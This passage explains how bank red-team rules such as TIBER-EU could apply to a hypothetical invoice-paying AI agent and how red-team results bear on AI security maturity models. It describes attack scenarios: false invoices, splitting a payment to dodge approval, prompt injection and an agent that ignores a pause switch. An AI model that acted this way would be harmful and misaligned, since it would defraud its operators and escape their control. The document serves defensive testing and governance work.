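The threat intelligence provider then spends about four to six weeks gathering information about the bank, such as leaked passwords, vulnerable software and web addresses that customers could mistake for the bank's, and about the groups that might attack it, including their motives and usual methods. The provider uses this information to propose scenarios, and the control team lead picks at least three. TIBER-EU requires one in which the attacker disrupts a service, one in which they alter data and one in which they obtain confidential information.

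This procedure bases the attacker model on something other than the bank's own preferences. A bank that wanted an easy test would have to persuade an outside provider to describe weak attackers, and then persuade the authority to approve that description. The invoice company could get some of the same benefit by having someone other than the agent's owner choose which criminals the red team imitates.

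In bank tests, no more than one scenario may depart from known threats to explore a possible future attack. This limit keeps the tests realistic, but it would suit AI agents less well. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so a threat assessment for an agent would have less to draw on. A strict limit on speculative scenarios could therefore exclude attacks that are new but quite likely.

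The testers spend two or three weeks turning the scenarios into a plan that sets out which methods they may use, which routes they expect to take and when they may need help. They don't have to follow the scenarios exactly. When an attack fails, the ECB expects them to find another way, as an advanced attacker would. The control team and the test manager must still agree to any changes to the approved plan, so that neither side can quietly change what is being tested.

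### The attack itself

The regulation requires the attack to last at least twelve weeks so that testers have time to get into the bank's systems, move through them and reach the flags. The testers report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week. The control team can stop the test at any time if it might damage a system.

A leak is the simplest way to spoil this stage because, as the European Commission points out, security staff who knew about the test would probably be more alert than usual. So only the people who need to know are told, and they use a code name for the test. At least one member of the control team must be able to find out about anything the defenders detect, so that the team can stop a false alarm from reaching the police or another outside body.

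If an employee discovers the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the test manager has to approve it. As a last resort, testers and defenders may finish the exercise together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers significant banks, also allows the test manager to refer a breach of secrecy to the ECB, decide that the test no longer qualifies for an attestation, or do both. If a bank breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, the ECB can end the test and require another.

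Testers can also run out of time at an obstacle that a patient criminal would eventually get past. The control team may then give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network or information about a system, so that they can test the later defences too. The control team has to log each leg-up, because otherwise a reader would think the testers had beaten a defence that held.

The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over a flag or disable a security control. By that standard, the invoice company could tell stuck testers its €5,000 approval limit, but it should not switch off the content filter for them. To learn what would happen without the filter, the company could try that after the attack phase, in a joint session between testers and defenders.

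### Two reports on the same attack

The testers have four weeks from the end of the attack to deliver their report. It covers the flags they reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, every leg-up they were given and the root causes of successful attacks. The defenders, who have only just learned of the test, have ten weeks from the same date to report what they detected, with the matching log entries.

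The testers and defenders then go through the attack step by step. If the testers recorded forty actions and the defenders noticed six, the comparison shows which thirty-four they missed. At the invoice company, the review would distinguish a false invoice that finance rejected as fraudulent from one that finance returned because it lacked an order number. Neither invoice was paid, but only the first rejection shows that somebody recognised an attack.

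Banks' testers can usually reproduce a weakness by repeating the same steps, but an agent may respond differently the second time, so the original record matters more in a test of an agent. *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, guidance from Amazon Web Services for companies that run agents, recommends recording each scenario's success criteria and the control that should detect it. It also recommends keeping scenarios, results and repairs in storage that preserves earlier versions, so that nobody can overwrite an awkward result unnoticed.

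The testers give their report to the control team, which passes it to the defenders and the test manager. A bank could in theory soften the report before passing it on, but this would be risky because the test manager has heard from the testers every week and can contact them directly. The invoice company has no test manager, so its management could edit a report with much less chance of anyone noticing.

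### A board committee as the client

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a way to protect a report without a supervisor. A company's audit committee, or a similarly independent board committee, commissions the red team and records the scope in its minutes. The executive whose project is under review cannot narrow that scope. Management may correct factual errors but may not delete, soften or rewrite findings. The team presents its report directly to the committee, and management's response goes in a separate document.

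If the company refuses the team access to something, the team can report the refusal as a finding. The committee then records whether it approves the project, approves it with conditions, postpones it, sends it back for redesign or rejects it. It also records which events would require another review.

Janssen designed this to test the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy, such as forecast savings or the ability to change suppliers, not to test security controls. He also says nobody has yet validated the design in practice. Still, the reporting rules do not depend on what the team tests. At the invoice company, they would stop the manager who promised the savings from choosing the scope or rewriting the result. A small company without an audit committee could give the same role to an owner or director with no stake in the project.

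The board would lack the expertise of a test manager, who should have cyber security experience and can challenge the testers' proposals. A committee that receives an unedited report but doesn't understand it may accept management's response without questioning it. Janssen also warns that a red team can become dependent on the organisation it reviews, and that his independence rules reduce this risk but don't remove it.

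TIBER-EU requires the testers to recommend repairs, while Janssen wants the red team to have no role in advising on implementation, to avoid a conflict of interest. A company could mostly satisfy both by asking the testers for recommendations and hiring someone else to carry them out.

### Opening the test to the public

Kennedy and colleagues propose recruiting testers from the public for exercises run with a public body. They argue that a developer's own red team often knows too much about what it is testing, prefers the developer's categories of harm and lacks diversity. They also think public exercises could help small companies that can't afford a red team. They base their proposal on three exercises from late 2024.

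In the first exercise, 457 US residents attacked three language models online as part of a NIST pilot. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The 30 highest scorers qualified for the second exercise, held in person at a security conference, where they attacked office software from four developers. The third exercise, run with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

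These exercises mostly tested what models write, so they provide little evidence about permissions, approvals or monitoring. Kennedy and colleagues say the format can produce meaningful results, but they report no success rates and no comparison with a professional team. Still, the first two exercises suggest that an open qualifying round can help with the shortage of testers by identifying skilled people who do not work for an AI lab.

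A public exercise also can't be as realistic as a bank test, because an organiser cannot recruit hundreds of strangers and keep the test secret from the defenders, and few companies would let those strangers test live systems. For the invoice company, an open contest against a copy of the agent could reveal new kinds of attack, which a small vetted team could then try on the full set of controls.

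### Sign-off comes before the repair

Once the authority has checked both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. When the authority has approved the plan and a summary of the test, it issues an attestation, which other EU authorities can accept instead of ordering their own test.

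The attestation confirms that the bank ran the test by the rules. It gives the dates, the functions in scope, any of those the testers did not reach, and whether the testers were internal. The ECB stresses that a test has no pass or fail, so a bank whose testers captured every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose testers captured none. A bank can also receive it before completing any repairs, because the authority approves the repair plan without waiting for the work. If a customer asked the invoice company for proof of a red-team exercise and received only a document of this kind, they would not know whether the agent still had the weaknesses the testers found.

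TIBER-EU has no separate retest stage. DORA partly fills the gap by requiring firms to have internal methods for confirming that every weakness is fully addressed. The *DORA* guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, lists proof that a firm has resolved its vulnerabilities among the documents supervisors may expect. Neither rule requires the original testers, or any outsiders, to check the repair.

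### Why somebody else should retest the repair

The engineer who repairs a control is poorly placed to test it. Suppose the invoice agent paid a false invoice, and the engineer concludes that the filter missed a suspicious phrase. The engineer adds the phrase to the filter, resends the invoice and sees the filter stop it. If the agent really paid because it accepts any invoice that quotes an open order number, the repair has failed, but the engineer's test can't reveal this because it relies on the same wrong diagnosis. An engineer with a deadline also has a reason to stop testing at the first good result.

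DORA requires independent parties, who may be the firm's own employees, to carry out its resilience tests. The sensible reading is that whoever makes a repair should not also test it. A colleague from another team might be independent enough to test a small repair. For a weakness that could cost the company €40,000, the firm could use the original red team, which knows how it got in, or a new team, which is more likely to try something different.

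The retest has to repeat the old attack more than once because agents respond differently from run to run. If an attack worked in one attempt out of five before the repair, and the repair did nothing, five repeats would still all fail 33% of the time. It takes 14 failed repeats to bring that chance below 5%, and 35 for an attack that works once in twelve attempts, like the rarest successes in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. These figures assume independent attempts.

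The retest also needs new attacks, because an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, as CAISI's red teamers and OpenAI's agents both did. In both cases, retesting only the old method would have made the fix look sufficient.

The EU rules partly provide for this. After going through the attack, testers and defenders hold a joint exercise in which they can discuss other routes or try them on live systems. But they have to finish it within ten weeks of the attack, by which time the bank may not have completed its repairs. The exercise can therefore show what a repair needs to cover, but it often comes too early to test the repair itself.

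A repair can also do harm. A stricter filter may block genuine invoices, and a new approval step may send the finance team too many requests. AWS recommends measuring an agent's quality before and after a red-team exercise. Measuring it before and after a repair too would show whether the extra security has disrupted the company's ordinary work.

### When to run another exercise

The published rules and proposals combine fixed intervals with events that require an earlier test.

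| Occasion | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Every deployment of an agent, and on a schedule in between | Automated scan | AWS |
| Regular dates that match the agent's risk | Red-team exercise led by people | AWS |
| A larger change, an incident or an upgrade | New test | FMA |
| Every year, for systems that support critical functions | Appropriate tests, not necessarily by a red team | DORA |
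| Every three years, for selected financial firms | Full threat-led test | DORA |
| An event the board named when it approved the project | New review | Janssen |

The full bank test is too slow to be an agent's only protection. If a bank uses the whole six months for preparation and then runs the shortest attack phase, the test takes 62 to 65 weeks from notification to the end of reporting, plus the time the authority takes to check the reports. By then, the supplier may have replaced the agent's model more than once. The ECB describes these tests as snapshots and, because of their cost, treats three years as the normal interval between them.

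AWS deals with this by running automated scans continuously and having people carry out occasional, deeper exercises. It considers testing only at the first deployment a common mistake, because attack methods develop and settings drift. AWS sells some of the tools it recommends, so it has a financial interest in frequent scanning, but its reasoning fits the evidence that model updates and new software can change an agent's resistance to attack.

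With an agent, the hard part is deciding what counts as a larger change, because the amount of engineering work is a poor guide. Replacing a bank's payment system takes months, and nobody could overlook it. At the invoice company, somebody can change the agent's model by editing one line of a settings file, and the supplier may change it without telling anyone. Rewording a few sentences in the agent's instructions could also weaken a control. It is better to judge a change by whether it affects something the control claim depends on, such as the model, its instructions, its tools, its permissions or the person who approves payments.

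Not every such change justifies twelve weeks of attacks. Giving the agent access to a second payment account raises the amount an attacker could steal, so a new exercise is probably worth the cost. After a minor model update from the supplier, the company could start by repeating the old attacks and trying a sample of new ones, then call in human testers if the results differ. Janssen's idea of listing the trigger events in advance helps here, because a manager who wants to avoid another test can always describe a change as minor afterwards.

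### What the organisation publishes and what it withholds

None of TIBER-EU's stages includes publishing the findings. The reports explain how to break into a bank, so the ECB wants strict control over who reads them, how long anyone keeps them and when they are destroyed. The contract forbids testers from disclosing results without authorisation. The authority can ask for versions that leave out details such as machine names and network addresses.

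A bank may share its summary, remediation plan and attestation with other authorities that need to recognise the test. National authorities look for weaknesses shared by several banks and pass on the general lessons without identifying the banks. DORA also allows financial firms to exchange threat information within trusted groups.

If testers find a weakness that puts the bank in immediate danger, the ECB wants the control team to tell the bank at once, rather than wait for the final report, so that repairs can begin. The team should describe the weakness fully while revealing as little as possible about the test. This keeps the exercise secret without leaving the bank exposed for the rest of the twelve weeks.

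These rules assume that the bank or its supplier can repair what the testers find. With an AI agent, the weakness may be in a model that thousands of other companies use, and an attack that works on that model may also work on others, as some attacks did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. If the invoice company's testers found such an attack, the model's developer would need the details, and other companies would benefit from a warning.

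Deciding how long to withhold the details is harder. Software companies can often publish a weakness safely once most users have installed the repair. Prompt injection has no complete repair, so waiting for one could mean never publishing, while a fixed deadline could give criminals a working attack. The EU bank rules set no period for this. In the meantime, the company could tell its customers what the testers tried to achieve, whether they succeeded and whether an independent retest confirmed the repair, without publishing the successful attack messages.

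## What red-team results can say about a maturity level

A customer who can't read the red team's report, such as the invoice company's bank, may instead ask whether the company's AI security is "at level four". Several organisations have published maturity models, which are scales with staged levels, but those levels measure different things. A clean red-team result can therefore be good evidence for level four on one scale and almost irrelevant to level four on another.

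### Two things called maturity

Most of these scales grade how well an organisation runs its security practice. An organisation earns a higher grade if it keeps a list of its agents, gives each one an owner, trains its staff and tests its defences regularly. Other scales grade how reliably a system behaves, usually at one task.

An organisation can do well on one kind of scale and badly on the other. The invoice company could have a careful policy, a named owner and a yearly red-team exercise while its agent still pays any false invoice that quotes an open order number. A disorganised company could buy an agent that its developer had secured very well. Attacking an agent produces direct evidence about that agent but much less about the organisation, mainly that somebody there arranged a test and how staff reacted to it.

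### What the published scales require

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) grades an organisation's security programme in twelve categories, such as governance, identity and incident response. Its five levels, from Initial to Efficient, follow the Capability Maturity Model. In each category, it lists one to three objectives that organisations typically meet at each level above the first. Adversarial testing is not one of the categories. The Alliance says the model does not determine whether a particular AI project is secure, and it publishes a separate catalogue of controls and a questionnaire for that purpose.

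*How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, is a ten-minute self-assessment in which respondents score their own organisations from 0 to 5. One of its 15 questions is about adversarial testing.

| Score | What the organisation has |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | No testing specific to AI |
| 2 | Ordinary penetration tests that include AI systems but don't test them deeply |
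| 3 | Basic imitation of attackers, with defences matched to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI |
| 4 | A dedicated AI red-team programme, automated attacks built into software releases, and coverage of every stage of an attack |
| 5 | Continuous testing, with automatic detection of new techniques |

No score depends on what the tests found. The question also has limited weight because it is one of five in a group called Protect. The other two groups are Utilize, which covers how the security team uses AI, and Govern. If each group's score is the average of its questions, an organisation that never attacks its AI systems could still score 4 on Protect by scoring 5 on the other four questions. It could also raise its overall stage by using AI to detect threats, which the Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves out of its own model. A stage on one scale therefore can't be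 converted into a level on the other.

In June 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, introduced a maturity model for agents in a report whose current edition is *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes the model's two axes. One runs from AT0 (AI tools that staff adopt without permission) to AT5 (agents the organisation built and controls itself). The other grades governance from Level 0, where nobody has recognised the special risks of agents, to Level 3, where the organisation monitors agents continuously and can pause them.

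For each agent, the organisation finds the cell where the two grades meet. A green cell means that governance matches the deployment, and a yellow cell means that security staff may not see everything. A red cell means that governance is too weak for the deployment, so the organisation should either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions. If the invoice company's staff set up their agent on a no-code platform, the agent would be AT3.

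In the magazine's summary of OWASP's model, red-teaming appears only at Level 1, where organizations rely on occasional tests and general AI policies instead of continuous monitoring. A yearly red-team exercise on its own therefore indicates low maturity under that model, though it might earn a 3 on SANS's question.

These three models grade what organisations do. The draft ladder from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, grades a system at a particular task, and it is the only one of the four in which a level depends on whether attacks succeed. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, define the levels by principles the agent has to satisfy:

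- R0, research grade: early evidence suggests that the agent may be able to do the task.
- R1, capable: it does the task correctly in usual circumstances.
- R2, bounded: it stays within its intended task.
- R3, in three parts: it protects confidential data, lets the user control it, and copes with unusual situations.
- R4, secure: it resists attackers, and people cannot turn it to harmful ends.
- R5, reliable: it meets the remaining requirements, such as being predictable and explaining its actions.

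Security is one of the later levels because an agent that fails at the earlier levels usually can't be very secure. The order also saves work, since MLCommons plans to build the test for a level only when some agent has passed the previous one.

In December 2025, the ladder was still mostly a plan. McGregor and colleagues reviewed research results for airline booking, retail orders, telephone support and running a vending machine. Only the vending results might have been good enough to justify a test for R1, and no agent had definitively reached the threshold, though the researchers expected that to change soon. They also found that no existing benchmark measured every form of resistance to attack, so no agent could yet have earned R4.

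### Finding holes every month, or passing once

If a payments firm's red team attacked its agents every week and found a serious vulnerability nearly every month, the firm would score 4 or 5 on SANS's question about adversarial testing, but none of its agents would deserve R4.

Suppose a small retailer with one agent hires a tester for two days, who sends twenty old prompt injections and reports that none worked. The retailer would score 2 or perhaps 3 with SANS. Its agent would not qualify for R4 either, because the test was narrow and nobody had established the earlier levels. But in a sales document, "no successful attacks" would look much better than the payments firm's list of serious holes.

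A customer choosing between the payments firm and the retailer would need more than their maturity levels or test results. If the payments firm keeps finding the same weakness, its repairs are not working. If each weakness is new and took longer to find than the last, its controls are probably improving. The retailer's result could come from excellent controls or terrible ones, while the payments firm at least knows some of its weaknesses.

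There is a good reason to give credit for a programme whatever it finds. If clean results raised an organisation's level, managers would have an incentive to hire weak testers and keep them away from weak systems. SANS's question avoids that incentive, but under it the payments firm could stop repairing anything and keep its 5 for testing. SANS gives its top score for incident response to organisations that keep learning from incidents, but that is a separate question, and the firm could fail it without losing a point for red-teaming.

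### From a clean result to level four

Even if the invoice company's red team obtains no false payments, a manager needs further evidence to conclude that the company is at SANS's stage four. That evidence must show that the test was strong, that it covered the controls stage four requires, that the result still holds, and that the invoice agent is typical of the company's other agents.

A test is strong if the red team would probably have broken a weak system. The best evidence of that is the red team's results against a deliberately weakened copy, together with the full record of what it tried. Interviews with the finance staff also help. If three of them mention that they knew the test dates, the test was weaker than it appears in the report.

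The argument from red-team results to a maturity level usually fails because the tests cover too little of the assessment. By a generous count, a red-team exercise on the invoice agent could provide evidence on seven of SANS's 15 questions: the agents' credentials, adversarial testing itself, built-in safeguards, detection, response, the audit trail, and whether staff recognise and report problems. An assessor has to read documents and talk to people to score the other eight, which cover things like the inventory of AI systems, supplier checks, the acceptable use policy and the risk register. Even on the seven, the evidence can be incomplete. For credentials, stage four requires the company to replace them automatically and remove them when an agent is retired. The red team might find one old credential that still works, but only a configuration review can show that there are no others.

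SANS also limits the overall stage to at most one above the Govern score and at most one above the lowest of the three group scores. A company that scores 2 on Govern therefore can't get past stage three. If the invoice company has no governance committee, no risk register and a policy that everyone works around, it won't reach stage four even with a perfect red-team result.

Changes since the test can invalidate a red-team result, so someone has to compare the current model, instructions, tools and permissions with those the red team attacked, and check the incident records since then. Maturity levels tend to last longer than test results. The Cloud Security Alliance considers a yearly reassessment reasonable, with quarterly checks on the most urgent gaps in larger or riskier programmes.

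The Cloud Security Alliance expects different parts of one organisation to be at different levels, so a result for one agent may not apply to the company's others. A product team that already runs agents for customers will probably be ahead of an older department that has just switched on an AI assistant. McGregor and colleagues make a similar point about systems with an invented example in which three companies adapt the same underlying model. Only the agent thoroughly engineered to manage a shop's stock could do that job reliably, and it was useless for selling cars.

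An assessor would therefore want a complete list of the invoice company's agents and a review of which controls they share. If every agent that can spend money goes through the same payment system with the same approval rule, the invoice test is some evidence about all of them, but not about an agent that the personnel department connected to payroll records without telling anyone. John Sotiropoulos, a leader of OWASP's work on agents, recommends that organisations find their most advanced agents and deal with the riskiest uses first, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is a sensible way to decide what to test, but a simpler agent with careless permissions could still fail after the most advanced one has passed.

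The four premises are also less certain together than individually. A reader who is 80% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% confident that all four are true.

### When a failed test refutes a level

A successful attack refutes a claimed level if the level's description rules out what the red team did. SANS's score of 3 for agents' credentials requires every agent to have its own identity, limited access and a documented human owner. If the red team finds one agent logging in with a finance employee's password, the company can't score more than 2. OWASP's Level 3 includes a switch that pauses an agent. If the agent keeps drafting payments after an operator presses it, the company is not at Level 3, even if its dashboards are good.

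By contrast, a successful attack doesn't contradict a 4 for adversarial testing. It is some evidence that the red-team programme works.

The Cloud Security Alliance's levels are harder to refute. The Alliance describes its objectives as indicators, so meeting one suggests an organisation is probably at or near a level, and missing one presumably suggests only that it probably isn't. Organisations may also substitute another objective that represents the level equally well. This flexibility suits a planning tool, but if no attack could count against a company's level, as with the security promises Herley criticised, a customer shouldn't treat the level as evidence that attacks will fail.

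On the MLCommons ladder, a single successful attack does not necessarily rule out a level either. The draft's principle for resisting attacks is that cheating the agent's owner should cost more than the alternatives. Suppose the invoice company's testers do €20,000 worth of work to obtain one €900 payment. That could be compatible with R4 if the attack works only once. If a criminal can reuse it, the attack becomes profitable at the 23rd payment, and the agent no longer satisfies the principle.

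When a maturity level describes a system, failing a red-team exercise is usually more conclusive than passing one. McGregor and colleagues make this argument about research benchmarks. If no agent can pass a simple airline booking test, we can safely conclude that none can do the job, but an agent that passes may have exploited a quirk of the test. One of their hypothetical agents scores well only because its developers trained it on the benchmark. Similarly, a filter could pass a red-team exercise only because engineers tuned it to last year's attack messages.

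### The reply that maturity models were never certificates

People who publish maturity models can fairly answer that they never offered them as proof of safety. The Cloud Security Alliance describes its model as a set of guidelines with no correct level of maturity. It thinks most organisations should not aim for Level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk very little. Many could reasonably aim for Level 3 or 4, and small ones for Level 2 or 3. On this view, a level helps a security manager decide where to spend next year's budget, and shouldn't be faulted for failing to predict whether an attack will work.

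This is a good reply when the level is used only for budgeting, but people also use levels to decide what agents may do. Ariel Fogel, who co-led OWASP's report, told organisations, "Don't operate in the red cells." Under that rule, a company that overrates its own governance will put its agent in a green cell and give it permissions it should not have. The Cloud Security Alliance also expects security leaders to defend their choices of level to boards and auditors, so people outside the security team rely on the level too.

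In a practitioner's blog post, *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme complains that two organisations can both claim OWASP's Level 3 and be rated the same, although one graded itself and the other published reproducible results from independent attackers. Saleme compares this with SOC 2, a common audit report on a service company's controls. A Type I report describes how the company designed its controls, while a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period.

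Some earlier maturity models ask for evidence, so Saleme goes too far in saying they all have the same blind spot. SANS tells organisations to score themselves no higher than 2 on anything they cannot support with a document, policy or metric. The Cloud Security Alliance lists what an assessor should inspect for each objective, such as logs, configurations and training records. According to the security company Tripwire, organisations can apply OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment through either a light questionnaire or a detailed audit of evidence. Still, none of these models requires an outside check, and a document can describe a control that doesn't work. A company that reports a level from the AI Maturity Assessment should at least say whether it used the questionnaire or the audit.

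To fix the problem, Saleme suggests adding the type of evidence as a third axis, with a limit on what each type can support. This draws on an evaluation of agent payment systems that sorted its findings into five classes. The first covers what testers learn from documentation or other static material, and the last covers isolation between contexts that they have confirmed against both positive and negative controls. If testers saw only that a payment system refused a suspicious request on arrival, they could report the refusal but not that the system enforces a spending limit, because they hadn't observed what happens when money moves.

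### Grading a claim about the invoice agent

Janssen's proposal for board-level red-teaming includes a scale with six grades for the quality of evidence: documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted and unknown. He designed it for strategic assumptions, but it also fits claims about a control fairly well.

The table applies each grade to the claim that no outsider can obtain more than €5,000 from the invoice company without a finance employee's approval. It shows evidence that would earn each grade and how Janssen thinks a board should treat it.

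| Grade | Evidence at the invoice company | What the board should do |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The agent's supplier says so in a sales meeting | Not base a decision on it |
| Inferred | Another firm with the same payment system has had no such loss | Record the uncertainty explicitly |
| Documented | The current settings send every draft above €5,000 to finance | Treat the claim as defensible unless something contradicts it |
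| Tested | The red team submitted sixty false invoices above €5,000, and finance received and rejected them all | Treat this as a stronger basis for approval |
| Contradicted | The agent split a false €30,000 invoice into seven drafts, and the payment system released them all | Redesign the control, reject the project or openly accept the risk |
| Unknown | The supplier refuses access to the payment system's log | Treat the missing evidence as a finding |

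Several rows can apply at once. The settings may match the documentation, and sixty large invoices may have gone to finance correctly, but €30,000 still left through the seven small drafts without anyone's approval. The claim is then graded "contradicted", whatever the other rows show.

The company could keep part of the claim by limiting it to single drafts above €5,000. The settings and the sixty invoices both support that narrower claim. The company should record it as a new claim and leave the old one on file as contradicted. Janssen's register makes this easier because it states in advance what observation would disprove each claim. It also names someone responsible for the evidence, not just for delivering the project.

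The scale is weakest at the grade "tested". Janssen gives that grade for an operational test, a simulation, a pilot, an audit or an independent review, so two days of old prompt injections would get the same grade as a long campaign by skilled attackers. A board that sees "tested" still has to ask who attacked, for how long and with what access. Reviewers may also grade the same evidence differently, and Janssen lists measuring their agreement among the studies the scale still needs.

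He also warns that a grade is not a probability. A board can't average "tested" and "asserted" into medium confidence, and counting the claims with good grades doesn't help if the most important claim has a bad one. The manager's claim that the company is at stage four has this problem because it rests on the premise that the company's other agents are as well controlled as the invoice agent. The company has tested the invoice agent, but unless somebody has looked at the others, that premise is only asserted.
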